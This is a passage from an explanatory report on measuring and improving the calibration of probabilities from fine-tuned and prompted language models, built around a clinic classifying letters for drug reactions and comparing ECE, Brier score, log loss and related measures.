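Fine-tuning can also leave a model underconfident, with probabilities less extreme than the outcomes justify. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned plain CamemBERT on one dataset of 1,386 transcripts of spoken French drug prescriptions. It classified 88% of the test transcripts correctly, but its ECE was 0.46. Overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, here 0.12, so at least 0.34 must come from underconfidence. The cause was probably too little training. The team chose the settings that classified best, which here meant roughly 420 small training steps, and these may have been too few for the logits to grow.

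A penalty meant to prevent overconfidence can make a model underconfident, as happened when Abumelha and colleagues fine-tuned a larger generative model, Mistral Nemo, on 100 examination notes. In a second phase of training, they added a penalty for extracting wrong details with high confidence. Over five passes through the data, the quality of the extracted details rose from 0.819 to 0.986, on a scale where 1 means full overlap with the experts' annotations. The model's average confidence stayed at 0.84 throughout, so ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.147, almost exactly the final difference between quality and confidence. The Brier score still improved from 0.087 to 0.036, because the extractions were so much better. These figures don't carry over directly to a classifier, because extracting details is a different task from classifying letters, and the team had adjusted the confidence scores and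 added random noise to them.

Abumelha and colleagues consider underconfidence the safer error in medicine. They are partly right for the clinic's decision. Underconfidence raises the probabilities of low-risk letters, so more of them cross the 0.10 threshold, and the clinic does more needless reviews but misses fewer reactions. If the decision were to stop a drug the patient badly needs, the threshold might be well above 0.5, and an underconfident model would leave some patients on a drug that is harming them.

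Research on image classifiers also suggests that newer networks may be underconfident, at least on some data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of web photographs. The newer ones were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Hekler and colleagues suspect that extensive pretraining and strong measures against overfitting cause the underconfidence, but they did not test this.

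Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the networks on medical datasets of 780 to 109,309 images, and their calibration ranking changed. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. They report no general underconfidence on these datasets. Calibration on a large public benchmark was thus a poor predictor of calibration after fine-tuning on medical data.

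## Getting a probability from a prompted language model

Fine-tuning on 160 letters tends to produce overconfident models, and many clinics have fewer labelled letters than that. A clinic with twenty labelled letters, or none, can prompt a large language model instead. Researchers call the prompt zero-shot if it contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains some. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the model cannot overfit the clinic's letters, but its output has also not been fitted to how often those letters report a reaction.

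### Three numbers for one letter

Suppose a letter reads: "Itchy rash on both arms since Tuesday. Started amoxicillin last week. Has also changed her washing powder." We prompt the model to answer yes or no to whether the letter reports a drug reaction that needs review.

A language model writes by computing a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Say that the first token of the answer is "Yes" with probability 0.62, "yes" with 0.10, "No" with 0.18 and "no" with 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is spread over tokens that answer neither way, such as "Possibly". Adding up the spellings gives 0.72 for yes and 0.20 for no, and dividing by their sum leaves out everything else:

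$$p = \frac{0.72}{0.72+0.20} = 0.78.$$

*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) obtained probabilities in this way. The approach works best with labels that differ in their first token. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong with longer answers, in which a model writes "appendicitis" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and 1.00. One existing method averages them and reports a confidence of 76%, but the probability of the whole word is their product, 31%. Once the model has written "append", the rest of the word is almost certain, so the high probabilities of the later tokens are not evidence for the diagnosis.

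The clinic can also ask the model for a percentage, and it might write "85". Many prompts instead ask how confident the model is in its answer, in which case "no, 90% confident" means a 10% probability of a reaction. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines stated and token probabilities. Its method starts the model's reply with "0.", reads the probability of each of the ten digits that could come next, and averages the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by those probabilities. If 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the result is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.87.

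The clinic can also run the same prompt repeatedly and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the answers vary, and 16 "yes" answers out of 20 give 0.80. If the model answers in one word, this share is only a noisy estimate of the token probability, with a standard error of about nine percentage points at 20 samples. Sampling adds information when the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning may differ between runs. The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes odds of 3.6 to 1 in favour of "yes" to 13 to 1, which raises the expected share of "yes" answers from 78% to 93% for the same model and letter.

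| Method | Value for this letter | Needs token probabilities | Runs per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 0.78 | Yes | 1 |
| Stated percentage | 0.85 | No | 1 |
| Share of samples | 0.80 | No | 20 |

All three values are far above the clinic's threshold of 0.10, so the choice makes no difference to this letter. The choice matters for letters near the threshold, where sampling is coarse. If the model answers "yes" to a letter one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will contain no "yes", and the clinic would then file the letter with a probability of zero.

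Access to token probabilities depends on the model. A clinic that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers always has them. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities. Proboszcz and Cichosz describe GPT-4.1, from 2025, as the last OpenAI series at the time to provide them, and only for the 20 most likely tokens. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026, *Jev in Medicine*) requested them from GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 and got incomplete results. Reasoning models pose another difficulty because their first token begins the reasoning, not the answer.

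### Label words and examples

The probability of "yes" depends on the model's training text and the examples in the prompt, as well as on the letter. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three biases in GPT-3, a model from 2020. The model favoured words common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". It also favoured whichever label was more frequent among the examples in the prompt, and whichever came last. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by one negative, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

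For a yes-or-no task, these biases mostly shift all the probabilities in one direction, so a model can rank cases well even when its probabilities are wrong. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the model classified far too many reviews as positive at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but would have been 94% accurate with a cut-off of 0.68.

Newer models are steadier, but wording still affects them. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, gave 23 models 8,742 items from 15 medical datasets and presented the answer options in different ways without changing their content. Reordering the options changed 10% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B and 6% of those from Gemma4-31B, two open-weight models from 2026, although each model's accuracy changed by less than one point. Turning each option into a separate yes-or-no question changed 17% of Qwen's answers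 and 12% of Gemma's, and lowered their accuracy by about four and three points respectively. The probabilities must have changed whenever the answer did, and they may have changed in many other cases too.

The choice of examples matters as much as their order. Proboszcz and Cichosz tested four open-weight models from 2024 on abstracts that experts had accepted or rejected for 15 reviews of drug treatments. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to performance on a rare class. A random ranking would average about 0.19. The models averaged 0.36 both without examples and with three chosen at random. Using the three labelled abstracts most similar to the new one raised the average to between 0.47 and 0.48, but forcing these to include one positive and two negatives lowered it to 0.38. One likely reason is that an abstract whose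 nearest neighbours are all positive is probably positive itself, so a model's preference for the label most frequent among its examples helps the ranking. The method needs a pool of labelled texts to choose from. The smallest dataset had 284 abstracts, and they did not test smaller pools.

### Subtracting the bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which measures the shift and removes it. The method keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the new text with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give "N/A" a 50% probability of being a positive review, but in their illustration GPT-3 gave it 62%. The method divides each label's probability for the new text by its probability for the empty text, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If an empty letter had a probability of 0.60 for "yes", the rash letter's odds of 3.6 would be divided by 0.60/0.40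 = 1.5, giving odds of 2.4, and its probability would fall from 0.78 to 0.71.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that several later methods subtract a reference value from a text's log-odds and differ only in the reference they use. Contextual calibration uses the log-odds of an empty text, domain-context calibration uses the log-odds of random words from the same field, and batch calibration uses the average log-odds of the texts to be classified.

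Despite their name, these methods don't calibrate probabilities in the sense that matters to the clinic, as Zhao and colleagues point out in a footnote. The reference point, an empty letter, gets a probability of 0.5, but only 20% of the clinic's letters are positive. Lowering the empty letter's probability to 0.20 would divide the rash letter's odds by a further four, from 2.4 to 0.6, a probability of 0.38. Batch calibration has the same problem, since it calls every letter with above-average log-odds positive, whatever the true share of positives. Balancing the answers also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, batch calibration restored balance in all 298 conditions where a model had come to give mostly one label, but restored accuracy in only 207.

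Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, found that subtracting a bias estimated from the examples could worsen calibration. With randomly chosen examples, this correction raised the average ECE of Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, from 25.7 to 27.8 percentage points over eight tasks. Adding more examples to the prompt usually made models more accurate but improved their calibration only slightly.

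Dhar and colleagues' method, CalibFormer, uses the examples in the prompt as a small test set. The language model predicts the label of each example from the ones before it, and CalibFormer records the probabilities and whether the prediction was right. A separate network uses this record to estimate how likely the model's answer for the new text is to be correct. Dhar and colleagues trained this network once, on other models and tasks, so the user does not have to train anything. On medical examination questions with random examples, CalibFormer lowered the ECE of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 11.3 to 4.1 points and that of a small Gemma 4 model from 28.8 to 7.6. When the examples were similar to the question, Qwen3.5-9B was already well calibrated, and CalibFormer raised its ECE from 4.4 to 5.6. The method needs token probabilities, or enough repeated samples to estimate them.

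### Training on human preferences

Companies train chat models further on human judgements of their answers, which rewards more certainty than the evidence supports. Suppose raters prefer "yes" for 70% of letters like the one about the rash. A model that always answers "yes" gets more approval than one that answers "yes" 70% of the time, even though the second matches the raters' split. Training therefore pushes the token probability of "yes" towards 1. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which token probabilities became less reliable after this kind of training.

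Language models often overstate their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion weights stated close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in nine models of the GPT-4o generation on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Nearly all the stated values were above 80 and in multiples of 5. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.87 with token probabilities and 0.70 with stated confidence. The Brier scores were much closer, at 0.09 and 0.10 respectively, and both token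 probabilities and stated confidence were generally overconfident.

Other comparisons have had different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study in which stated confidence did better than sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better for less common questions, and a third in which agreement between samples did better than stated confidence. It adds that the best method can change with how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a method that did better in a published study will also do better on its own letters.

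### Samples that share an error

Agreement between samples shows how consistent a model's answers are, but consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a letter might mention a penicillin allergy from childhood. If the model classifies every mention of an allergy as a new reaction, all 20 samples will be "yes" and the estimated probability will be 1. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

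*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared agreement between answers over 20 repeats with the average stated confidence. Agreement had a lower ECE for Gemini 3 Pro (0.17 against 0.22) but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.30 against 0.28). Repeating a question therefore did not guarantee a well-calibrated probability, although the margins of uncertainty were wide and diagnosing ultrasound cases is harder than reading a letter.

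### Predicting outcomes from patient data

In two studies from 2025, researchers prompted language models for the probability of a diagnosis or event and compared them with classifiers trained on the hospitals' own data. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) used records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% an arrhythmia and 11% heart failure. They turned vital signs and laboratory results into sentences and prompted Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over the tasks, the AUROC was no better than chance, at 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated percentages.

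The token probabilities always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. For sepsis, their ECE was 0.07, slightly better than the locally trained classifier's 0.09, because these probabilities were fairly close to the true share of 43%. For heart failure, where the true share was 11%, their ECE rose to between 0.21 and 0.25. The stated percentages were unstable: Llama3's ECE for heart failure dropped from 0.77 to 0.01 when Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description. A clinic that tried only the second prompt might have concluded that the model was almost perfectly calibrated.

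Gao and colleagues also tried using the language model only to turn each description into a vector, then trained a conventional classifier on the vectors. This did nearly as well as the baseline for sepsis. A clinic with some labelled letters could do the same, although it would again face the problems of training on few cases.

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 1,500 records from each of two hospitals. The models predicted discharge within 24 hours at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and transfer from the emergency department to intensive care in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. The study compared them with boosted decision trees, apparently trained on the full datasets of 28,880 and 393,576 records.

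| Model | Vanderbilt AUROC | Vanderbilt Brier | MIMIC-IV AUROC | MIMIC-IV Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

Giving every patient a probability of 0.50 produces a Brier score of 0.25. At Vanderbilt, GPT-4's percentages scored no better than this, and GPT-3.5's scored worse. On MIMIC-IV, GPT-3.5 had an apparently good Brier score of 0.060 but an AUROC close to chance, probably because few patients went to intensive care and the model gave nearly everyone a low probability. Adding examples to the prompt improved GPT-4's Brier scores and worsened GPT-3.5's.

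These results are a poor guide to the clinic's task. The models had to forecast events or infer diagnoses from numbers, while a clinic letter usually says whether there was a reaction. The trees also had far more training data than the clinic could offer.

### Reading what a text says

Prompted models are much more accurate when the answer is in the text, but their calibration still varies. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients seen for possible or confirmed breast cancer. The models chose from fixed options to identify facts such as the side of the tumour. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are both from 2024 and have the same number of weights, were similarly accurate (95.7% and 95.0%), but their ECEs were 0.123 and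 0.039 respectively.

The first model was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 83%. The second was overconfident, at about 99%. Its low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration, because its overconfidence could not exceed its error rate, which was only 5%. Medical specialisation did not help. MedGemma-27B had an accuracy of 93.7% and an ECE of 0.193. The questions were somewhat easier than those in real use, because the team dropped the 12.6% of reference answers that changed when the oncologist who wrote them repeated the work after two months.

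Calibration was much worse on more varied tasks. In *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (2025), De Oliveira, Garber and colleagues tested nine models, including Flan-T5-XXL (2022) and Medicine-Llama3-8B (2024), on BLURB, a benchmark of 13 biomedical text datasets. The average calibration error, adjusted to give credit for partly correct answers, was 27.3% when confidence was measured by agreement between samples, 42.0% when the model stated its confidence, and 44.2% when the two were combined. Corrections fitted afterwards reduced the errors to a few percentage points at most.

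Proboszcz and Cichosz's comparison of outputs is the closest to the clinic's yes-or-no task. Over their 15 sets of abstracts, a plain yes or no averaged 0.23 on the precision-recall measure, a stated score from 0 to 5 averaged 0.26, and token probabilities averaged 0.36. With well-chosen examples, the best open-weight model reached 0.50. GPT-4.1 mini and nano reached 0.34 and 0.44, while a conventional classifier trained on the labelled abstracts reached 0.56. Proboszcz and Cichosz conclude that token probabilities are more reliable than stated scores, but their measure depends only on ranking, so it doesn't show whether token probabilities are better calibrated.

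### Results for newer models

The percentages that models state have become better calibrated since GPT-4o, at least on examination questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions from 20 medical specialties. GPT-4o had an average ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The average ECE across all six models ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, although some of that spread is chance because each specialty had only 100 questions.

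Models released in 2026 show no obvious further improvement. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked GPT-6 Sol for a probability for every option on three medical benchmarks, with and without reasoning. Its ECE ranged from 0.084 to 0.146, it was overconfident on all three, and reasoning made almost no difference. On examination questions with reasoning, it gave 93% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 86% of those were right. Of the answers it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, only 41% were right. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on blistering diseases of the mouth. The two had similar Brier scores but ECEs of 0.25 and 0.08.

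Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted option and writes no text. Its developer trained it to make these probabilities match observed frequencies. Jev's ECE on the examination questions was 0.063, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's. But on PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract, both models had an ECE of 0.141. The calibration of *MedJev* (2026), a medical system of the same type, also varied by task, with an ECE of 0.04 on examination questions and 0.14 on emergency department decisions.

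PubMedQA is closer to the clinic's task than an examination is, because the model has to judge what a text reports. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning was 78% accurate on it but assigned its answers an average probability of 92%. A single human annotator also agreed with the reference answers 78% of the time, so some of the model's apparent errors may be cases on which competent readers differ. A calibrated model would still assign lower probabilities to those cases.

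## Choosing a measure of calibration

Most of the comparisons in the last two sections use ECE. Researchers compute it in several ways and have recently proposed alternatives, and the same model can look overconfident by one measure and underconfident by another. When choosing a measure, it helps to ask whether a perfectly calibrated model would get the best possible score, and whether a useless model could get that score too.

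### Confidence in the answer or probability of a reaction

Top-label ECE, the usual version in studies of language models, compares a model's confidence in its chosen category with how often that choice is right. In the clinic's test set, the model answers "no reaction" for the 50 letters of the low group with a confidence of 0.95, and 46 of those answers are right. It answers "reaction" for the 10 letters of the high group with the same confidence, and 7 are right. Top-label ECE puts all 60 letters in one group because their confidence is the same. The model is right on 53 of them, or 88%, which gives a gap of seven points for the group, but it is off by 3 points when it answers "no reaction" and by 25 points when it answers "reaction".

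Both errors are toward overconfidence, so they add up and the total is still 0.0875. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. That could easily happen with the SciBERT model for Cochrane summaries, which was overconfident about "conclusive" and underconfident about "unclear".

In the middle group, the model gives letters a 0.40 probability of a reaction, which is too high because only 25% report one. Judged by its top label, however, the model looks too cautious, because it answers "no reaction" with a confidence of 0.60 and is right 75% of the time. The clinic reviews letters with a reaction probability of 0.10 or more, so it needs to know whether that probability is right, whichever answer is more likely.

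Class-wise ECE does this for every category. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, define it as the average over $C$ categories of an ECE computed separately for each:

$$\text{CWECE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{ECE}_c.$$

With two categories, both have the same ECE, because if the probability of a reaction is 15 points too high, the probability of no reaction is 15 points too low. With more categories, the average ECE can look good even when one category is poorly calibrated, so it is safer to report each category's ECE as well.

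### How the grouping changes the result

Equal-width groups divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, often ten. The clinic's letters occupy three of the ten intervals, which gives the same ECE as before, 0.0875. Equal-size groups each contain the same number of letters. With two groups of 40, the upper half combines the high and middle groups with ten letters from the low group. If one of those ten is positive, the upper half has an average prediction of 0.45 and an observed frequency of 0.325. The lower half has an average prediction of 0.05 and an observed frequency of 0.075, and the ECE is 0.075. With all 80 letters in one group, the ECE would be 0.05. Merging groups can lower ECE but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. Very small groups tend to inflate ECE, because chance alone produces gaps between the average prediction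 and the observed frequency.

Neither equal-width nor equal-size grouping works well when positives are rare. Henning and colleagues tested the two methods on MIMIC-III, a set of about 53,000 hospital notes with 8,930 possible diagnosis and procedure codes, and on RCV1, a collection of news articles with 103 topics, computing the error separately for each code or topic. With equal-width groups, 40% of the non-empty groups on MIMIC-III and 73% of those on RCV1 held ten cases or fewer. With equal-size groups, nearly every group consisted of predictions close to 0, and a single wide group held all the cases where the model predicted that the label applied.

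### Why rare categories look well calibrated

Suppose a hospital has 8,000 letters, 80 (1%) of which report a reaction. A model gives 100 letters a probability of 0.90, but only 40 of these are positive. It gives the other 7,900 letters 0.005, which is almost exactly right. The 100 flagged letters are the only ones anyone will act on, and their probabilities are 50 percentage points too high. But they make up only an eightieth of the dataset, so the ECE is about 0.006. A model that gave every letter a probability of zero would have an ECE of 0.01 and would never find a reaction.

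Standard ECE can be low for a rare label even when a model often misses it. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) found this on a benchmark of reports on faulty medical devices, which has 1,154 possible labels. For many labels outside the most frequent group, standard ECE was below 1% although the models often missed the label. These labels occur in at most 1% of the training reports, so a model that never predicted them would also have an ECE of about 1% or less.

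Predictions can also have a perfect ECE without any discrimination between positive and negative letters. If the clinic gives all 80 letters a probability of 0.20, they form one group with a prediction of 0.20 and a frequency of 0.20, so the ECE is 0. On a new set of letters, the ECE would differ from 0 only by chance, as long as the share of positives stayed the same. If the clinic chose by ECE alone, it would prefer these predictions to its model's, although they have no clinical use.

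### Intercept and slope

The calibration intercept and slope need no groups. The slope $b$ comes from the logistic regression described earlier, which also estimates a constant, $a'$. For the intercept, the coefficient of the logit is fixed at 1, and the regression estimates only the constant $a$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + \text{logit}(p).$$

An intercept below 0 means that the probabilities are too high on average, and one above 0 means that they are too low. The clinic's intercept is −0.58. Lowering every logit by 0.58 would cut each letter's odds by 44%, and the probabilities would then add up to 16, the number of positives observed. The constant $a'$ in the slope regression is −0.83 and has a different meaning, so a reported "intercept" is ambiguous unless the regression is named.

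The clinic's slope is 0.56, well below 1, so its probabilities are too extreme as well as too high. Together, $a'$ and $b$ describe this model's errors almost completely. The regression gives frequencies of 0.08, 0.26 and 0.69 for the three groups, and the observed frequencies are 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70. By contrast, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX gave probabilities that were too low throughout, but their spread was about right. Van Calster and colleagues found an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 (95% confidence interval for the slope 0.83 to 1.05).

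Both regressions fail when a model gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because the logit is infinite. This happens easily when the probability is the share of "yes" answers in 20 samples. The analyst has to replace such values first, for instance with 0.01 and 0.99, and the slope may depend on the values chosen. The slope is undefined for the uniform predictions of 0.20, because every letter has the same logit.

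### Smoothed curves

A flexible curve can show errors that a straight line on the logit scale would miss. Loess, a common method, estimates the frequency at each probability from the cases with nearby predictions, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Splines fit a curve by joining short polynomial curves. Both methods avoid dividing predictions into groups, which can put a letter at 0.11 together with one at 0.19 and separate it from one at 0.09.

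The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute difference between the predictions and such a curve across all cases. If the clinic used the fitted regression above as its curve, the ICI would be 0.085, close to the ECE of 0.0875. A related index averages the squared differences. Van Calster and colleagues point out that both indices depend on the choice of smoother, much as ECE depends on the grouping.

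Van Calster and colleagues regard the plot as the main tool for assessing calibration, because no summary number shows where the errors are and in which direction. For example, halving all the clinic's probabilities improves the ECE from 0.0875 to 0.075, even though the model now underestimates the risk of every letter. The plot shows this underestimation because all three groups are above the diagonal. They also advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, an older significance test for calibration. In a small sample it often misses a real problem, and researchers then wrongly present the result as proof of good calibration.

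### Log loss and the parts of the Brier score

Log loss is the cross-entropy used in training, averaged over the test cases. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. The clinic's model has a log loss of 0.449, compared with 0.500 for a model that predicts 0.20 for every case.

Log loss and the Brier score differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A positive letter with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum for log loss, and one with a probability of 0.000001 adds 13.8. A letter can add at most 1 to the sum for the Brier score. If a positive letter has a probability of 0, log loss is infinite, regardless of the probabilities for the other 79 letters.

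Splitting the Brier score shows whether a model's weakness lies in its ranking or in its probabilities. With $o$ for the overall frequency of positives and the same groups as before,

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - o)^2 \;+\; o(1-o).$$

The first term is the calibration part, the average squared gap between predictions and frequencies. The second is the discrimination part, which grows as the groups' frequencies move apart and which lowers the score. The third depends only on how common positives are. The split is exact when all cases in a group have the same prediction, as we assume here. For the clinic,

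$$0.133 = 0.014 - 0.041 + 0.160.$$

Correcting every group's probability perfectly would remove the 0.014 and bring the score down to 0.119. Any further improvement would require better discrimination.

Log loss can be split in the same way, and its calibration part for the clinic is 0.058. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) derives a measure called calibration loss from such a split and argues that it is better than ECE. The paper recommends using calibration measures to diagnose a system during development and proper scores to judge its performance. The following table supports this recommendation.

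| Predictions for the 80 letters | AUROC | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | Net benefit at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's model | 0.78 | 0.0875 | 0.449 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 for every letter | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.111 |
| Groups corrected to 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.125 |

ECE is the same for the useless predictions and the corrected ones, while log loss and the Brier score put the useless ones last.

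The Brier score also needs a point of comparison. Predicting the overall frequency for every case scores 0.16 when 20% of cases are positive, but 0.0099 when 1% are, which looks excellent. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by the score of those constant predictions and subtracting the result from 1. A scaled score of 0 means the model does no better than the overall frequency, and 1 means it is perfect. The clinic's scaled score is $1 - 0.133/0.160 = 0.17$.

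### Confident errors in accurate models

A highly accurate model can still be overconfident, as RoBERTa was on the full TREC data. *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned small and large language models with logistic regression, which it treats as a well-calibrated baseline. The language models classified better but were markedly overconfident. Judged by ECE and the Brier score, however, they sometimes appeared better calibrated than logistic regression.

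In an invented example, a language model classifies 1,000 texts with a confidence of 0.99 each and gets 960 right, so its ECE is 0.03. A logistic regression classifies the same number with a confidence of 0.84 each and gets 880 right, so its ECE is 0.04. The language model has the lower ECE, but it makes 40 errors, four times the 10 its probabilities imply. The logistic regression makes 120 errors, fewer than the 160 implied by its probabilities. ECE gives a three-point gap the same weight at 0.99 as at 0.84, although the gap matters far more at 0.99, where a user would expect almost no errors.

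Fonseca and colleagues' remedy is the Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each group of similar confidence. By this score, the language models were much worse calibrated than the usual measures suggested. But balancing changes which probabilities score best. Take a group with confidence $c$ in which a share $r$ of the answers is right. A right answer has a squared error of $(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $c^2$, so the ordinary Brier score for the group is

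$$r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = r$, where the model is calibrated. If right and wrong answers count equally instead, the score becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.5$, whatever the value of $r$. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time would score 0.45, while one that always claimed to be 50% confident would score 0.25. Other fixed weights have the same effect. If right answers have a weight of $w$, the best confidence is $w$, and this equals the true accuracy only by coincidence.

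With equal weights, therefore, a perfectly calibrated model does not get the best Balanced Brier Score. A poor score shows that a model is confident when it is wrong, but a calibrated model with high accuracy is also confident when it is wrong. If it is right on 96% of the texts to which it gives 0.96, it also gives 0.96 to the 4% it gets wrong. Fonseca and colleagues' calibration curves, which also showed overconfidence, are better evidence for their conclusion. A clinic with a very accurate model can check for overconfidence by comparing the number of errors that the probabilities imply with the number observed, as in the example of 10 and 40.

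### Measuring error on positive cases only

Because standard ECE was so low for rare labels, Agarwal and colleagues used a version that includes only the cases to which a label really applies. Every such case has an outcome of 1, so the observed frequency is 1 in every group, and the gap is always 1 minus the predicted probability. As they show in an appendix, the formula for a label with $N_+$ positive cases then reduces to

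$$\text{ECE}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} p_i.$$

This measure is 1 minus the average probability given to the true positives, so it ignores the groups and all the negative cases. For the clinic's model, the 16 positive letters have an average probability of 0.553, which gives a value of 0.45. Correcting the model's probabilities to 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70 lowers that average to 0.404 and raises the value to 0.60. The model therefore scores worse after its overconfidence is corrected, while a model that gave every letter a probability of 1 would get a perfect score of 0.

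For a calibrated model, the average probability among positives is the mean of $p^2$ divided by the mean of $p$, because cases with higher probabilities turn up among the positives more often. The expected value is therefore

$$\text{ECE}_+ = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(p^2)}{\text{mean}(p)},$$

and it is zero only if every probability is 0 or 1. A calibrated model can score zero only if it never makes a mistake.

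A calibrated model with imperfect discrimination could easily have an error of 0.45. This was the best value among the models Agarwal and colleagues tested, so it does not support their conclusion that all the models were "markedly underconfident". A model is correct to give a low probability to a rare label that it cannot recognise reliably. The pattern across labels fits this explanation. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the error rises from 0.32 on the most frequent labels to 0.48, 0.67 and finally 0.86 on the rarest, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 0.74 to 0.64, 0.53 and 0.12.

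The measure penalizes the prompted models even more. They provide probabilities only for the labels they write down, so the team counted every other label as zero, and each missed label adds the maximum error of 1. Kimi-K2-Instruct had a value of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.09, so most of the 0.97 probably reflects missed labels. Some of these models may really be underconfident, but testing this would require including the negative cases, for example by comparing the sum of a label's probabilities over all reports with the number of reports that have that label.

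Van Calster and colleagues call a measure improper if wrong probabilities can score better on average than the true ones. One of their examples is the mean absolute prediction error, the average distance between each probability and its outcome. $\text{ECE}_+$ is the same quantity computed only on positive cases, and it is also improper.

### Tasks with many labels

A hospital note often has several diagnosis codes, and calibration can be measured for the whole set or for each code separately. The probability of a whole set is of little use. If a model gives a 99% probability to its answer on each of MADE's 1,154 labels, multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about one in 100,000 that all the answers are right.

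Some earlier studies pooled the decisions on all labels and computed one ECE. Henning and colleagues explain that pooling can conceal errors. Suppose a model gives two codes a probability of 0.60 in the same number of notes. If one code applies to 40% of its notes and the other to 80%, the pooled frequency is 0.60, which matches the model's probability even though that probability is wrong for both codes.

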